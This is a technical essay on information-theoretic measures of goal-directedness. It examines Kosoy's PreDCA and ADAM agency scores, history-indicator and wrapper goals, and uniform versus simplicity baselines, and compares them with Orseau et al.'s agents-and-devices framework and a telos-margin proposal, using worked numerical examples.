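Even after the subtraction, a high score can have explanations other than a goal. The score depends only on the policy, so a table listing a chess master's reply to every position would get the same score as the master. The formula does not distinguish the two, though one might say that the goal is the master's and the table inherited it.

The probability that a policy with a net score of t is random depends on how many random policies we look at, so it isn't simply 2⁻ᵗ. Among a billion policies drawn from the baseline, we should expect up to about 950 with net scores of 20 bits or more. If the billion also includes one real agent, most of the high scorers may well be random. The threshold has to be about 30 bits before we expect fewer than one random policy to reach it.

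### Finding the agents

An AI following *PreDCA* uses the net score to choose between programs as well as between goals, because infinitely many programs would have done everything a person has done so far. These programs differ in what they would do in situations that haven't come up. According to *PreDCA*, the AI should choose the one with the highest net score.

As stated, this choice seems to favour programs that are more competent than the evidence supports. Suppose the machine will take 1,000 presses, and we have seen only the first 40, with the slip on press 17. One candidate program keeps slipping about once every 40 presses, for a total of 25 mistakes. Another makes the same first 40 presses and then never slips again. On the "every tenth" goal, the agency term is about 835 bits for the first program and 990 for the second. The rule prefers the second by about 155 bits, although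 one slip in 40 presses is evidence for the first. Applied to people, the rule would attribute more competence to them than they have shown.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy noted that the protocol still needs a way to choose between equivalent programs, which she thought would probably be based on description length. That wouldn't help with the button-presser, because a program that never slips again is also likely to be shorter than one that slips 24 more times at irregular points.

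Once the AI has found agents, it must identify the one it is supposed to help. *PreDCA* narrows the candidates to **precursors**, agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. Many agents meet this condition, so the user should also be causally close to the AI when it starts up. For example, a person typing at the keyboard is a better candidate than someone in the next room. The AI then adopts the goal that the user had before it started running, which removes any incentive to change what the user wants.

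A further filter uses only the agency term, requiring the user's g to lie in the range we would expect for a human. This is meant to exclude very capable agents elsewhere that might simulate the AI's surroundings so that it mistakes them for its user. The filter would also exclude a program that flawlessly continues a human's behaviour if its g were far enough above the human range, but that wouldn't identify which program the AI should use instead. Somebody also has to work out the human range, which means little until we have settled what counts as a person's actions, because g can double when we describe the same actions differently.

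The later version of the protocol follows the same general plan but uses ADAM to detect agents. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI identifies all the agents and then the user among them. It discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one, and otherwise infers the user's goal. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, using the goal of each hypothesis's own user. This requires a threshold above which a program counts as an agent. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy warns that if the threshold is wrong, or if another agent is in the room, we risk an AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a teleporter merges a scientist with an insect.

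### Three versions of ADAM

ADAM measures a policy without fixing the goal or the environment prior. Kosoy varies the prior by changing M, a universal machine, which is roughly a programming language. The prior for M gives high probability to environments with short programs in that language. K(U,M) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the goal U and the machine M together.

She defines three versions and calls them g, g′ and g″. To avoid confusion with the agency term, write A, A′ and A″ instead. As before, let B be the set of policies that do at least as well as π, now on the goal U under the prior for M. Then

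$$A(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'\in B}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\Big)$$

$$A'(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(B)}-K(U,M)\Big)$$

$$A''(\pi)=\log_2\,\mathbb{E}_{(U,M)\sim\psi}\Big[\frac{1}{\xi(B)}\Big]$$

Here ξ is a simplicity baseline, and ψ is a similar distribution over pairs of goals and machines. The term "sup" means the highest value over all pairs, or the limit if there is no highest.

A′ is the best net score, with an added penalty for the prior. A replaces the share of policies in B with the description length of the simplest policy in B. This can't lower the result by more than a constant, because the simplest policy has a baseline probability of roughly 2 to the minus its description length, and B as a whole has at least that much. But it might raise the result. For example, a million policies that each take 60 bits to describe together have about as much probability as one 40-bit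 policy. If they were the only policies that do as well on some goal, A would count 60 bits for that goal and A′ only about 40.

A″ averages over all pairs, giving simpler ones more weight, whereas A′ uses only the best pair. The average includes the best pair, so A″ is at least as high as A′, again up to a constant. It could be higher if many pairs fit about equally well. With 1,024 pairs that each have a net score of 5 bits, A′ is 5 bits and A″ is about 15.

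If we extend PreDCA's rule to pairs, the total weight is roughly 2^A″ and the best pair's weight is 2^A′. The best pair's probability is therefore about 2^(A′−A″), or one in 1,024 in the example. If A′ and A″ never differed by more than a constant, the best pair for any policy would have at least some fixed fraction of the probability.

Kosoy left open whether A′ and A″ both equal A up to a constant, and she gives no direct inequality between A and A″. She slightly prefers A because she could prove a stronger result about it. There are arbitrarily complex policies for which A is close to their description length, which is roughly the maximum for a computable policy. For A′, she could show only that it gets arbitrarily high.

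Kosoy's conjecture that random policies have low agency can also be stated precisely. A program that outputs a fixed policy must be at least as long as the policy's description length. A can't be much higher than that description length, so a highly agentic policy needs a long program. A short program that tosses coins might get around this, because most sequences of k tosses have a description length of about k, so the program can easily produce very complex policies. The conjecture is about whether any of that complexity counts as agency.

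Let R be a program that turns an endless supply of coin tosses, r, into a policy. The conjecture is that, up to a constant,

$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[A(R(r))\big]\;\lesssim\;K(R)$$

On average, then, the agency of the result could come only from the program, never from the coin.

For A′, this follows from the bound on chance scores. The bound also holds for pairs, because the factors 2^−K(U,M) also add up to at most 1. So a policy from the baseline reaches an A′ of t bits with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. Suppose the baseline feeds coin tosses to a universal machine, which reads a program and passes the remaining tosses on to it. With probability 2^−K(R), the machine reads R and then draws policies exactly as R does. Policies from R must therefore reach t bits with probability at most 2^(K(R)−t), since otherwise the baseline would exceed its bound of 2⁻ᵗ. It follows that the average A′ for policies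 from R is at most K(R) + 1.44 bits.

The argument doesn't settle the conjecture for A, because A may be higher than A′. Coin tosses produce many complex policies, and A depends only on the length of the simplest policy in B, not on how many other policies B contains.

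## Why a goal that merely rewards the observed behaviour gains little

No goal gives a policy a higher agency term than its own history-indicator goal. Policies that act alike in every situation they can reach produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so they score equally on every goal. The policies that do at least as well as π therefore always include all those that behave exactly as π does. On the history-indicator goal, only these policies do as well, because any departure that could happen lowers the expected utility below 1.

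With 40 presses and nothing to observe, only π itself behaves like π. The agency term is then −log₂ of π's probability in the baseline, which is 40 bits if the baseline is uniform. On the three-hour heater, every policy behaves exactly like 2¹⁴ of the 2²¹ policies, including itself, so the indicator scores 7 bits. We can simplify the calculation by treating policies that behave alike as one policy.

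### The cost cancels the gain

A simplicity baseline gives π a probability of about 2^−K(π), so the agency term on the history-indicator goal is about K(π) bits. For a policy that takes 5,000 bits to describe, the term is about 5,000 bits.

The goal also takes about 5,000 bits to state. A few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into a program for the goal. They run the policy on the observations in the history, compare its actions with the recorded ones, and return 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise. The goal's description length therefore exceeds the policy's by at most a constant.

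We can also get the policy from the goal. On the button machine, a program can try all 2⁴⁰ lists of presses and output the one that is worth 1. If there are observations, the program looks at each point for an action after which the history can still end up worth 1. The search might take longer than anyone could wait, but K counts only the length of the program. So the two description lengths differ by at most a constant, and if I_π is the history-indicator goal of π,

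$$\text{net score}(\pi, I_\pi)\;=\;g(\pi|I_\pi)-K(I_\pi)\;\approx\;K(\pi)-K(\pi)\;=\;0$$

The constant doesn't grow with the policy's length. If the extra instructions take 50 bits, the goal scores about −50 whether the policy takes 5,000 bits or five million. Some policies have many longer programs besides their shortest one, which makes them more probable in the baseline than 2^−K(π), but this only lowers the agency term.

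A net score of about zero is no better than the constant goal's. The constant goal takes hardly any bits to state, but picking out the policy then takes all 5,000, whereas stating the indicator takes 5,000 bits and picking out the policy then takes no more. Either way, the full description of the policy is as long as it was without a goal.

Part of this argument applies to every goal. The agency term can't be much higher than K(π), so a goal that takes longer to describe than the policy scores below zero, up to the constant.

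For a run that never ends, the exact indicator is not an allowed goal, because Kosoy's definition of ADAM requires goals to be computable and no finite stretch of history can establish that an agent will match the policy forever. A discounted version avoids this problem by giving a reward of ½ for the first step, ¼ for the second and so on until the agent first departs from the policy. A program can compute the total to any accuracy from finitely many steps, and the bits cancel as before.

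Moving the policy from the goal into the environment prior doesn't help either. A prior that punishes any departure from an arbitrary list of 5,000 switch settings takes about 5,000 bits to state. Putting half the list in the goal and half in the prior takes 2,500 bits for each, and ADAM subtracts their combined length. In her 2020 note, Kosoy gave essentially this reason for thinking that nobody could cheat the definition by encoding the policy in either place.

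### The wrapper objection

A reader of that note wasn't convinced that penalising complicated goals would achieve anything. If a reward of the kind that Leike and colleagues constructed is given only for following a particular policy, the reward's program is the policy's own program plus a few bits of extra code. Any policy therefore counts as optimising a reward that is only slightly more complicated than the policy itself. Did Kosoy accept that so few bits should decide which policies are goal-directed?

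Kosoy replied that she considered the overhead very large. To be acceptable, it would have to be "substantially negative", meaning that the goal must be much simpler than the policy. Under her 2020 definition, a wrapped policy is about as complex as the policy itself, so it gives a score of about zero.

The reader then argued that any way of compressing the reward would also compress the policy, because one can recover the policy from the reward, and asked how a policy could ever be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy agreed that a policy can't be much more complex than the wrapped goal, which merely rewards the observed behaviour. But other goals can be much simpler than the policies that serve them, and under her definition, a policy is intelligent only if it has such a goal.

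The wrapper gives every policy a goal with a net score near zero, but a policy may also have another goal with a higher score. Similarly, a zip archive can store any file uncompressed after a short header, but this doesn't make all files equally compressible.

A stronger objection is that "the best policy for goal U" is itself a description of a policy, and it is only a constant number of bits longer than the description of U. If a program can follow that description, the best policy for a short goal is never long, whether the goal is contrived or sensible. Kosoy had seen this problem when she wrote the note, which is why she penalised time and memory as well as length. The definition can work without those penalties because some goals have no computable best policy. So her reply deals with the wrapped goal, but it takes more work to show that a sensible goal can score above zero.

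### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) faces a similar difficulty. It compares two ways of describing a system. A "device" description gives the mapping from inputs to outputs directly, while an "agent" description gives the function that the system optimises. The paper assigns each kind a prior probability of one half and applies Bayes' rule to the observed behaviour.

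One of their examples of what might be a substantially negative overhead is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, but the goal of winning at Go is easy to state. The thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

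Orseau and colleagues point out that if the prior depends only on description length, the device descriptions include an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that interpreter. In the other direction, the wrapper describes any deterministic device as an agent with a few extra bits. The best agent description and the best device description therefore have almost the same length.

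They also consider a prior that penalises devices for computation time. This gives agents an unfair advantage, because the formalism doesn't count the computation needed to find their best actions, and everything may look like an agent. To correct this, they suggest giving each goal a prior of 2 to the minus twice its length. A wrapped 5,000-bit policy then has a penalty of about 10,000 bits as an agent, compared with 5,000 bits plus the time penalty as a device. But this also doubles the penalty on sensible goals. Kosoy's score counts the goal's length only once and relies on the comparison with other policies for the rest of the penalty.

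The problem can't arise in their experiments, because a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons and the only candidate goals are to reach the red, green, blue or magenta one. Restricting the list of goals like this works well if somebody already knows which goals the agent might have.

Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The wrapper loses this advantage because it has to run the whole policy to evaluate a history.

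### Policies that toss coins

The construction assumes a deterministic policy, and this matters for a reason that has little to do with wrappers. Suppose a controller tosses a fair coin for each of the 40 presses, and the goal is worth 1 if every press is "yes" and 0 otherwise. The controller's expected utility is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. If the baseline consists of the 2⁴⁰ fixed lists, only "always yes" does at least as well as the controller, because every other list has an expected utility of zero. The controller therefore gets an agency term of 40 bits for a goal that it almost never achieves. It also gets 40 bits for the goal of never pressing "yes".

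With a uniform baseline and a goal that takes 10 bits to state, the coin has a net score of 30 bits. This doesn't contradict the earlier bound on chance scores, because that bound covers policies drawn from the baseline, and the coin-tosser isn't one of the fixed lists. We could add randomised policies to the baseline, or score only deterministic policies, as Kosoy's 2023 definition does. A simplicity baseline also reduces the problem, because the agency term for hitting a particular list is then about the list's description length, which is also roughly the number of bits needed to state the goal.

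### What changes with a uniform baseline

Suppose the policy makes n choices between two options, with no observations. A uniform baseline gives every policy a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so the indicator earns n bits however simple the policy is. It still costs only about K(π) bits, so its net score is

$$n-K(\pi)$$

This is large for any regular behaviour. The table gives the indicator's score for four policies on the 40-press machine. The description lengths are again invented, and for simplicity the indicator has the same description length as the policy.

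| Policy | K (bits) | Net score, uniform baseline | Net score, simplicity baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 10 | 30 | about 0 |
| "No" on every tenth press | 16 | 24 | about 0 |
| The same, with a slip on press 17 | 24.3 | 15.7 | about 0 |
| A list of coin tosses | 43 | −3 | about 0 |

Longer runs produce absurd scores. A lamp that blinks on and off a million times might take 100 bits to describe. Under a uniform baseline, the goal of blinking in exactly that way has a net score of about 999,900 bits, so the lamp would count as highly goal-directed.

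Information theorists call n − K(π) the **randomness deficiency** of a list, a measure of how far the list is from looking like coin tosses. Fewer than one list in 2ᵗ has a deficiency above t bits, because there are too few short programs to describe more, so a high score all but rules out coin tossing. But it doesn't distinguish a lamp or a stuck button from a person. The subtraction removes the history-indicator goal's advantage only if the baseline already favours regular policies as much as the description length favours regular goals.

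### A goal that copies a brain

One commenter on *PreDCA* asked which distribution the random policies come from, and supposed it was uniform over all action sequences. The commenter argued that if a person takes more actions than there are bits in a description of their brain, the AI would conclude that the person's goal is to act exactly as that brain would, but wasn't sure whether this was plausible.

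Let b be the number of bits needed to specify the brain and whatever is needed to run it. If the person makes T choices with m options each, the copying goal scores T × log₂ m bits under a uniform baseline and takes about b bits to specify. With two options per choice, the net score is positive exactly when the commenter's condition holds. With more options, fewer choices are enough.

Suppose b is 10¹⁵. Someone who makes one yes-or-no choice every second for 80 years makes about 2.5 billion choices, about 400,000 times too few for the copying goal to score above zero. If we instead describe their actions as a thousand binary commands a second to each of 600 muscles, the total is about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ bits, which is enough. So whether the copying goal scores above zero can depend on how finely we describe the actions.

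That sum counts sequences of actions, as the commenter did, which makes the problem look much smaller than it is. A policy also specifies what the person would have done if they had observed something else, and a policy drawn uniformly at random has to get all of those choices right too. If a new yes-or-no observation comes before every choice except the first, T choices involve 2ᵀ − 1 situations the person might face. After 50 choices, there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ situations, so the copying goal's gain already exceeds its penalty.

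Even if copying has a positive net score, it may not be the inferred goal, because another goal may score higher. If the person serves some shorter goal perfectly, that goal also earns the maximum agency term, so it scores higher than copying. Copying scores higher only when the person's mistakes lower the shorter goal's agency term by more bits than its shorter description saves. In the earlier example of yes-or-no choices, if the person chooses correctly 90% of the time, the shorter goal falls short of the maximum by about 0.47 bits per choice. If the length of its description is negligible, copying overtakes it after about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ choices.

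A simplicity baseline prevents this. A description of the brain also describes the person's policy, so the policy has a baseline probability of at least about 2⁻ᵇ, and no goal can score much more than b bits, however many actions there are. If the policy has a much shorter description than the brain does, the copying goal takes fewer bits to state, but its agency term falls by the same amount.

### Rewarding one exact history

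The history-indicator goal rewards agreement with the policy whatever the observations are. An observer who has seen only one run might write a cruder goal, worth 1 if the history is exactly the one that occurred and 0 otherwise. The two goals are the same on the 40-press machine, because there is nothing to observe, but in general the cruder goal has to specify the observations as well as the actions.

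Specifying the observations in the goal does not raise its score. Any policy that takes the recorded actions is as likely as π to meet the recorded observations, so it does equally well. A policy that would depart from the recorded actions has an expected utility of zero.

Suppose the thermostat runs the heater for a million hours. As before, a warm reading follows "on" 90% of the time and "off" 20% of the time. The readings are partly predictable, so a good compression program could store them in about 603,000 bits, or roughly 0.6 bits each. The actions follow from the readings, so if the thermostat takes 50 bits to describe, the whole history takes about 603,050 bits.

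Under a uniform baseline, matching a million recorded actions gains a million bits, so the exact-history goal has a net score of about 397,000. If the readings were coin tosses, each would take a full bit to specify, and the net score would drop to about −50. The history-indicator goal gains far more than the exact-history goal does in either case, because it requires the right action in all 2^1,000,000 − 1 situations that the thermostat might have faced, and it takes only about 50 bits to specify.

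Under a simplicity baseline, the thermostat, which takes the recorded actions, has a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The exact-history goal therefore gains at most about 50 bits, but its penalty is still about 603,050 bits, so its net score is roughly −603,000. The history-indicator goal still scores about zero.

*PreDCA* gives the example of a table whose goal is to be exactly the table it is. This table does even worse than the thermostat. If we treat it as having no choices, it has only one possible policy, so its agency term is zero on every goal.

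### Patching a sensible goal

Instead of replacing a sensible goal altogether, we could add a clause to it, such as "and press 'no' on press 17". Let B be the set of baseline policies that do at least as well as π on the original goal. If the clause takes priority over everything else, the policies that do as well on the patched goal are the members of B that also take the required action. The agency term therefore rises by

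$$-\log_2 \Pr\big[\,\text{action } a \text{ at step } t \;\big|\; \text{policy in } B\,\big]$$

Suppose first that the original goal doesn't depend on the action taken at the step the clause names. Under a uniform baseline with two options, half the policies in B take the required action, so the clause gains 1 bit. Naming one of 40 steps takes about 5.3 bits, naming the action takes another bit, and the words that attach the clause to the goal take a few more. In a run of a million steps, naming the step alone takes about 20 bits. Having more options doesn't help, because with m options the clause gains log₂ m bits but naming the action takes the same number.

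A clause adds more to the score when it requires an action that the original goal counts as a mistake. Of the 41 policies that do at least as well on the "every tenth" goal as the controller that slips on press 17, only one makes that slip, so requiring it adds log₂ 41, or about 5.4 bits. Naming the press takes 5.3 bits, so the clause raises the net score only if we can say "except on" in less than a tenth of a bit. If that takes 3 bits, the net score falls from 18.6 to 15.7.

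A policy with four slips in irregular places shares its B with 102,090 others, so requiring those exact slips gains 16.6 bits. There are 91,390 ways to choose four presses out of 40, so naming the slips takes 16.5 bits, plus the bits needed to specify that there are four. The gain and the added length nearly match because the agency term already counts the ways of making this many mistakes, and an irregular patch uses about as many bits to pick one of them.

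A patch that follows a regular pattern can raise a goal's score considerably under a uniform baseline. Suppose a controller presses "no" on every tenth press and "yes" on all the others. Adding "but 'no' on every tenth press" to the goal of pressing "yes" then gains 16.6 bits, the same as naming four irregular slips, but the penalty is only 6 bits. This seems right if somebody wants every tenth press to be "no", but the result is the same if a fault jams the button every tenth time.

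When a policy receives observations, regular patches take even fewer bits to describe relative to what they add to the score. Suppose a heater controller always switches on in the 20th hour, whatever the earlier readings, although its goal doesn't depend on that hour. There are 2¹⁹ possible sequences of earlier readings, and a random policy has an even chance of switching on after each. The clause "and be on in hour 20" therefore adds 524,288 bits to the score and might take 10 or 15 bits to describe. If the clause applied only after one particular sequence, it would add 1 bit and might take 19 bits just to specify the readings.

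Under a simplicity baseline, both kinds of patch roughly break even again. For press 17, suppose the perfect "every tenth" policy takes 16 bits to describe and each policy with one slip takes 24.3. The 40 policies with a slip are then together only an eighth as probable as the perfect policy. The agency term is 15.8 bits without the clause and 24.3 with it, so the clause adds 8.5 bits and takes 8.3 to state. The clause about every tenth press, which takes 6 bits to state, now adds about 6. Under this baseline, following an extra instruction makes a policy rarer by about the number of bits needed to state the instruction, whether the instruction reflects a wish or a fault.

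On these numbers, the "every tenth" goal scores −0.2 bits, no better than the history-indicator goal. The baseline is about as likely to produce a controller that follows the pattern perfectly as a random program is to state the goal. Under a simplicity baseline, a goal scores well above zero only if the baseline is much less likely to produce a policy that serves the goal as well as π does than a random program is to state the goal.

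## When the intended goal wins

No goal has a higher agency term than the history-indicator goal, so the intended goal can win only by having a shorter description. To find out how much shorter it has to be, we subtract one net score from the other. If U is the intended goal and I_π is the history-indicator goal of the policy π,

$$\text{net}(\pi,U)-\text{net}(\pi,I_\pi)\;=\;\big[K(I_\pi)-K(U)\big]-\big[g(\pi|I_\pi)-g(\pi|U)\big]$$

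The first bracket is the number of bits that the shorter description saves, and the second is the number of bits by which U falls short on the agency term. As before, B is the set of baseline policies that do at least as well on U as π does, and we treat policies that behave alike as one. Then g(π|I_π) is −log₂ ξ(π) and g(π|U) is −log₂ ξ(B), so the second bracket is the logarithm of ξ(B)/ξ(π). If we also ignore the wrapper that turns a policy into its indicator, K(I_π) equals K(π), and the intended goal wins when

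$$K(\pi)-K(U)\;>\;\log_2\frac{\xi(B)}{\xi(\pi)}$$

With a uniform baseline, the right side is the base-2 logarithm of the number of policies in B.

Both sides are message lengths, as when we described the controller's presses by way of its goal. The left side is the number of bits we save by stating the goal instead of the policy, and the right side is the number of bits needed to pick out the policy from those that do at least as well on the goal. If the goal is 100 bits shorter than the policy and 1,024 policies do at least as well, picking out the policy takes 10 bits, so the goal wins by 90 bits.

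Statisticians choose between models of data in a similar way. Under the minimum description length principle, which *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) summarises, the best explanation minimises the length of the model plus the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained. The model captures regularities and leaves the peculiarities of the sample in the remainder. Here the goal is the model and the policy is the data. The remainder consists of the policy's mistakes and any choices that don't affect the goal. The history-indicator goal corresponds to a model that contains the entire sample.

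With a simplicity baseline, −log₂ ξ(π) is about K(π), so K(π) cancels from both sides and the condition becomes g(π|U) > K(U). The indicator's net score is then about zero, so the intended goal wins if its own net score is positive.

### The 40 presses, concluded

In the 40-press example, the pattern goal's utility is the number of presses that match a fixed pattern. Suppose this goal takes 12 bits to state. The baseline is uniform, so the indicator's agency term is always 40 bits, and its net score depends only on the length of the policy's description.

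| Matches | Net score of the pattern goal | Net score of the indicator | Pattern goal's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 − 12 = 28 | 40 − 12 = 28 | 0 |
| 36, with irregular slips | 23.4 − 12 = 11.4 | 40 − 33.8 = 6.2 | 5.2 |
| 30, with irregular slips | 9.8 − 12 = −2.2 | 40 − 40 = 0 | −2.2 |

With 40 matches, the policy is the pattern, so stating the goal instead doesn't shorten the description. No other policy does as well, so no further information is needed to pick this one out. The wrapper would put the indicator a few bits behind, but with descriptions this short, a change of programming language could reverse that. Near ties are common when computation isn't counted, because a short program can work out the policy from the goal and the environment prior.

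With 36 matches, a description of the policy has to include the slips. The pattern takes 12 bits, the number of slips (anything from 0 to 40) takes 5.36, and specifying which of the 91,390 possible sets of four presses they fall on takes 16.48, for a total of 33.8 bits. Stating only the pattern takes 21.8 fewer bits, but picking the policy out of the 102,091 that do at least as well takes 16.6. The pattern goal therefore wins by 5.2 bits, or odds of about 37 to 1.

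Almost all of the pattern goal's lead comes from the number of slips, which has to be included in the indicator's description but not in the pattern goal's, because Kosoy's rule sets the cut-off at whatever the policy achieved. If we instead spread prior probability evenly over the possible cut-offs, the pattern goal drops to 6.2 bits and the indicator to 5.2, so the odds are only about 2 to 1. Longer runs widen the lead only slowly. Over a million presses with a tenth of them wrong at random, both goals would have net scores of about 531,000 bits, and the pattern goal would lead by about 20 bits.

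With 30 matches, the pattern no longer helps describe the policy. Giving the pattern and the ten slips would take 47 bits, whereas listing the presses takes about 40, so the indicator's net score is roughly zero, while the pattern goal's is −2.2. Only one random policy in 900 matches the pattern this often, which would be impressive if someone had named the pattern beforehand. But there are 4,096 strings of 12 bits, and if each described a different pattern, a random policy would match four or five of the patterns at least this well on average. The behaviour therefore doesn't support the pattern goal.

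### What moves the balance

As long as the slips are irregular, the policy's performance has little effect on the pattern goal's lead over the other goal, which stays between 5.1 and 5.3 bits from 39 matches down to 34. Each further slip makes the policy longer to describe, but it also lets more policies do at least as well, and the two effects nearly cancel. Performance matters much more for whether the pattern goal is worth positing at all. The pattern goal's net score is 22.6 bits at 39 matches, 5.9 at 34 and 1.4 at 32, and falls below zero at 31.

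The length of the goal also cancels as long as the shortest description of the policy includes the pattern. If the pattern took 16 bits instead of 12, both net scores at 36 matches would fall by 4. But at 24 bits, the pattern goal would score below zero, and the indicator would score higher if it listed the presses instead.

Under this rule, regular errors in effect count as deliberate and irregular ones as failures. If the four slips fall on every tenth press, the 6-bit clause about tenth presses shortens the policy's description to 18 bits, and the indicator scores 22. The pattern goal still scores 11.4, so it now loses by 10.6 bits.

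In all these cases, the policy is barely harder to describe than the goal and the slips. The intended goal wins more clearly when the task is to open a safe. Suppose the safe opens after only one sequence of 30 left and right turns, the controller gets no feedback until the end, and the environment prior includes the combination. The goal "the safe opens" might take 8 bits to state. Only one policy in 2³⁰ achieves it, so the agency term is 30 bits and the net score is 30 − 8 = 22. If the combination is irregular, the indicator has to list all 30 turns, which takes about 30 bits, so its net score is about zero.

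The intended goal's lead over the indicator grows with the number of situations that one short goal covers. Suppose there are a hundred safes, each with its own combination, and the goal of opening as many as possible takes 12 bits to specify. A policy that opens them all has an agency term of 3,000 bits and a net score of 2,988 on this goal, while the indicator scores about zero. Mistakes lower the score only slightly. A policy that opens 99 of the safes has the same B as about 107 billion others, which lowers the agency term by only 36.6 bits.

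This result also holds under a simplicity baseline, which gives simpler policies more probability. A list of 3,000 irregular turns is about as improbable under that baseline as under a uniform one, so the policy that opens every safe keeps nearly all of its 2,988 bits, but the policy that matches the 12-bit pattern perfectly drops from 28 bits to about zero.

The goal of opening the safes can be this short because the prior contains the combinations, and the net score doesn't penalize the prior's length. ADAM does, and a prior that includes all the combinations takes about 3,000 bits to state, which eliminates the lead. If the prior instead makes all combinations equally likely, every policy opens the same number of safes on average, so the agency term is zero.

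Either treatment can be reasonable. An observer who knows the combinations and only wants to find out what the safecracker is after has no reason to count them against the goal. A theorist who is free to choose any prior does need to count them, because for any list of 3,000 turns, one can imagine a hundred safes that it would open.

### How much behaviour a long goal needs

A goal's net score is positive only when its agency term exceeds its description length. When the agency term is smaller, the net score is negative, and a description of the policy that leaves out the goal does better. The bound on chance scores has the same threshold, because it does not limit how often a random policy reaches a net score of zero.

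Long goals therefore need a lot of evidence. Consider a run of yes-or-no choices with nothing to observe, and suppose that the goal determines the right answer each time. With a uniform baseline, a perfect policy earns 1 bit per choice. If it answers correctly a fraction p of the time (with p above one half), it earns about

$$1-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per choice over a long run. The number of choices has to be at least K(U) divided by this amount. The table applies the formula to a goal of a million bits, roughly a novel's worth of well-compressed text.

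| Choices that are correct | Bits earned per choice | Choices needed | Time at one choice per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 million | 12 days |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 million | 22 days |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 million | 2 months |
| 60% | 0.029 | 34 million | 13 months |
| 55% | 0.0072 | 138 million | 4.4 years |

These are minimums for earning any credit. Choices that don't affect the goal earn nothing, so a person whose goal is relevant to one choice in ten needs ten times as long.

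Beating a simplified version of the goal can take much longer. Suppose a 10,000-bit summary of the million-bit goal gives the same answer except on one choice in a thousand, at irregular points, and the policy follows the full goal perfectly. Each disagreement then favors the full goal by about 11.4 bits, but its description is 990,000 bits longer. Making up that difference takes about 87 million choices, or almost three years at one per second. If the policy also makes random errors on a tenth of its choices, each disagreement is worth only about 2.5 bits, and it takes around 390 million choices, or 12 years.

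The agency term assumes that we know the entire policy, including what it would have done in situations that never arose. This is why observations appear to make the task far easier. With a yes-or-no observation between choices, a policy that would be right in every situation scores over a million bits in just 20 choices, but an observer who watches one run sees only 20 of its answers.

With a simplicity baseline, a goal longer than the policy never gets credit, however much behaviour we observe. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy interprets ADAM as something like the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

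Kosoy also considers policies that a machine with n internal states can carry out. We can describe such a machine by a table that gives its next state and action for each combination of state and observation. With 1,000 states, two observations and two actions, the table has 2,000 entries of about 11 bits each, or 22,000 bits. A goal much longer than that can't score well on the machine's behaviour, even if the machine runs for a century. The table's length, which grows in proportion to n log n, also limits the machine's ADAM score. Kosoy left open whether any of these machines come close to that limit.

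### The telos margin

The LessWrong post *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, by the user Plinthist, proposes a similar comparison. It begins with the saying that humans are "adaptation executors" rather than utility maximisers, meaning that they act on a collection of evolved habits. Plinthist points out that anything that executes adaptations also maximises a goal that rewards executing them, so the difference must lie in which description is more effective.

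Plinthist measures this with an agent's **telos**, the gap between the complexity of its behaviour and the complexity of the simplest goal that the behaviour optimises. The complexity of the goal includes an extra term, the number of bits needed to pick out the agent's behaviour from all the behaviours that optimise the goal. In the notation used here,

$$\text{telos}(\pi)\;=\;K(\pi)+C-\min_U\Big[K(U)-\log_2\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big[\pi'=\pi\;\big|\;\pi'\text{ optimises }U\big]\Big]$$

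Here ξ is a simplicity baseline, and C is the length of the wrapper. (A footnote in the post gives C the opposite sign, apparently by mistake.) The extra term keeps the constant goal from winning, since every behaviour optimises it.

If π is optimal for U, B contains exactly the policies that optimise U. Apart from the constant, U's contribution to the telos margin is then the intended goal's lead over the indicator, which is the difference between the two sides of the winning condition. Plinthist's wrapped goal is the zero point, so telos can't fall below about zero.

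Plinthist gives three examples. A paperclip maximiser has enormous telos because its behaviour is very complicated but its goal is little more than a program for recognising paperclips. This assumes there is no short way to compute the behaviour from the goal. A pocket calculator has almost no telos because its goal would be to display the right answer, which is as complicated to state as what the calculator does. Humans are somewhere in between.

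One commenter objected that no utility function fits an agent that always cycles from state A to B to C and back to A. Plinthist replied that a goal may depend on the whole history. The agent has hardly any telos under such a goal, because the goal only restates its behaviour.

The main difference from Kosoy's score is that a goal is a candidate under telos only if the behaviour is exactly optimal for it. The controller with 36 matches isn't optimal for the pattern goal, so that goal is not a candidate, but a goal that includes the four slips would be.

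This restriction may affect the inferred goal more than the score. Suppose the safecracker opens 99 of the hundred safes and fails on number 37. Plinthist evaluates behaviour with a universal prior that favours simple environments, but we can instead use the prior that contains the combinations. The goal of opening every safe is then ruled out. Opening every safe except number 37 is a goal that takes about 7 bits more, and picking out what the safecracker did at number 37 takes another 30. Its telos is therefore about 2,951 bits, almost the same as the net score for the original goal. But on Plinthist's account, the safecracker doesn't care about safe 37, and someone who wanted to help it would leave that safe shut.

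*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) starts with the same restriction and then relaxes it. Its measure compares the probability of getting the observed policy in two ways. The first is to draw a reward function at random and then draw a policy that is optimal for it, and the second is to draw a policy uniformly at random. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second resembles the telos margin, but it uses a uniform baseline and sums over all the rewards instead of taking the single best one. One version favours sparse rewards, which are nonzero for only a few of the possible moves, instead of penalising long descriptions.

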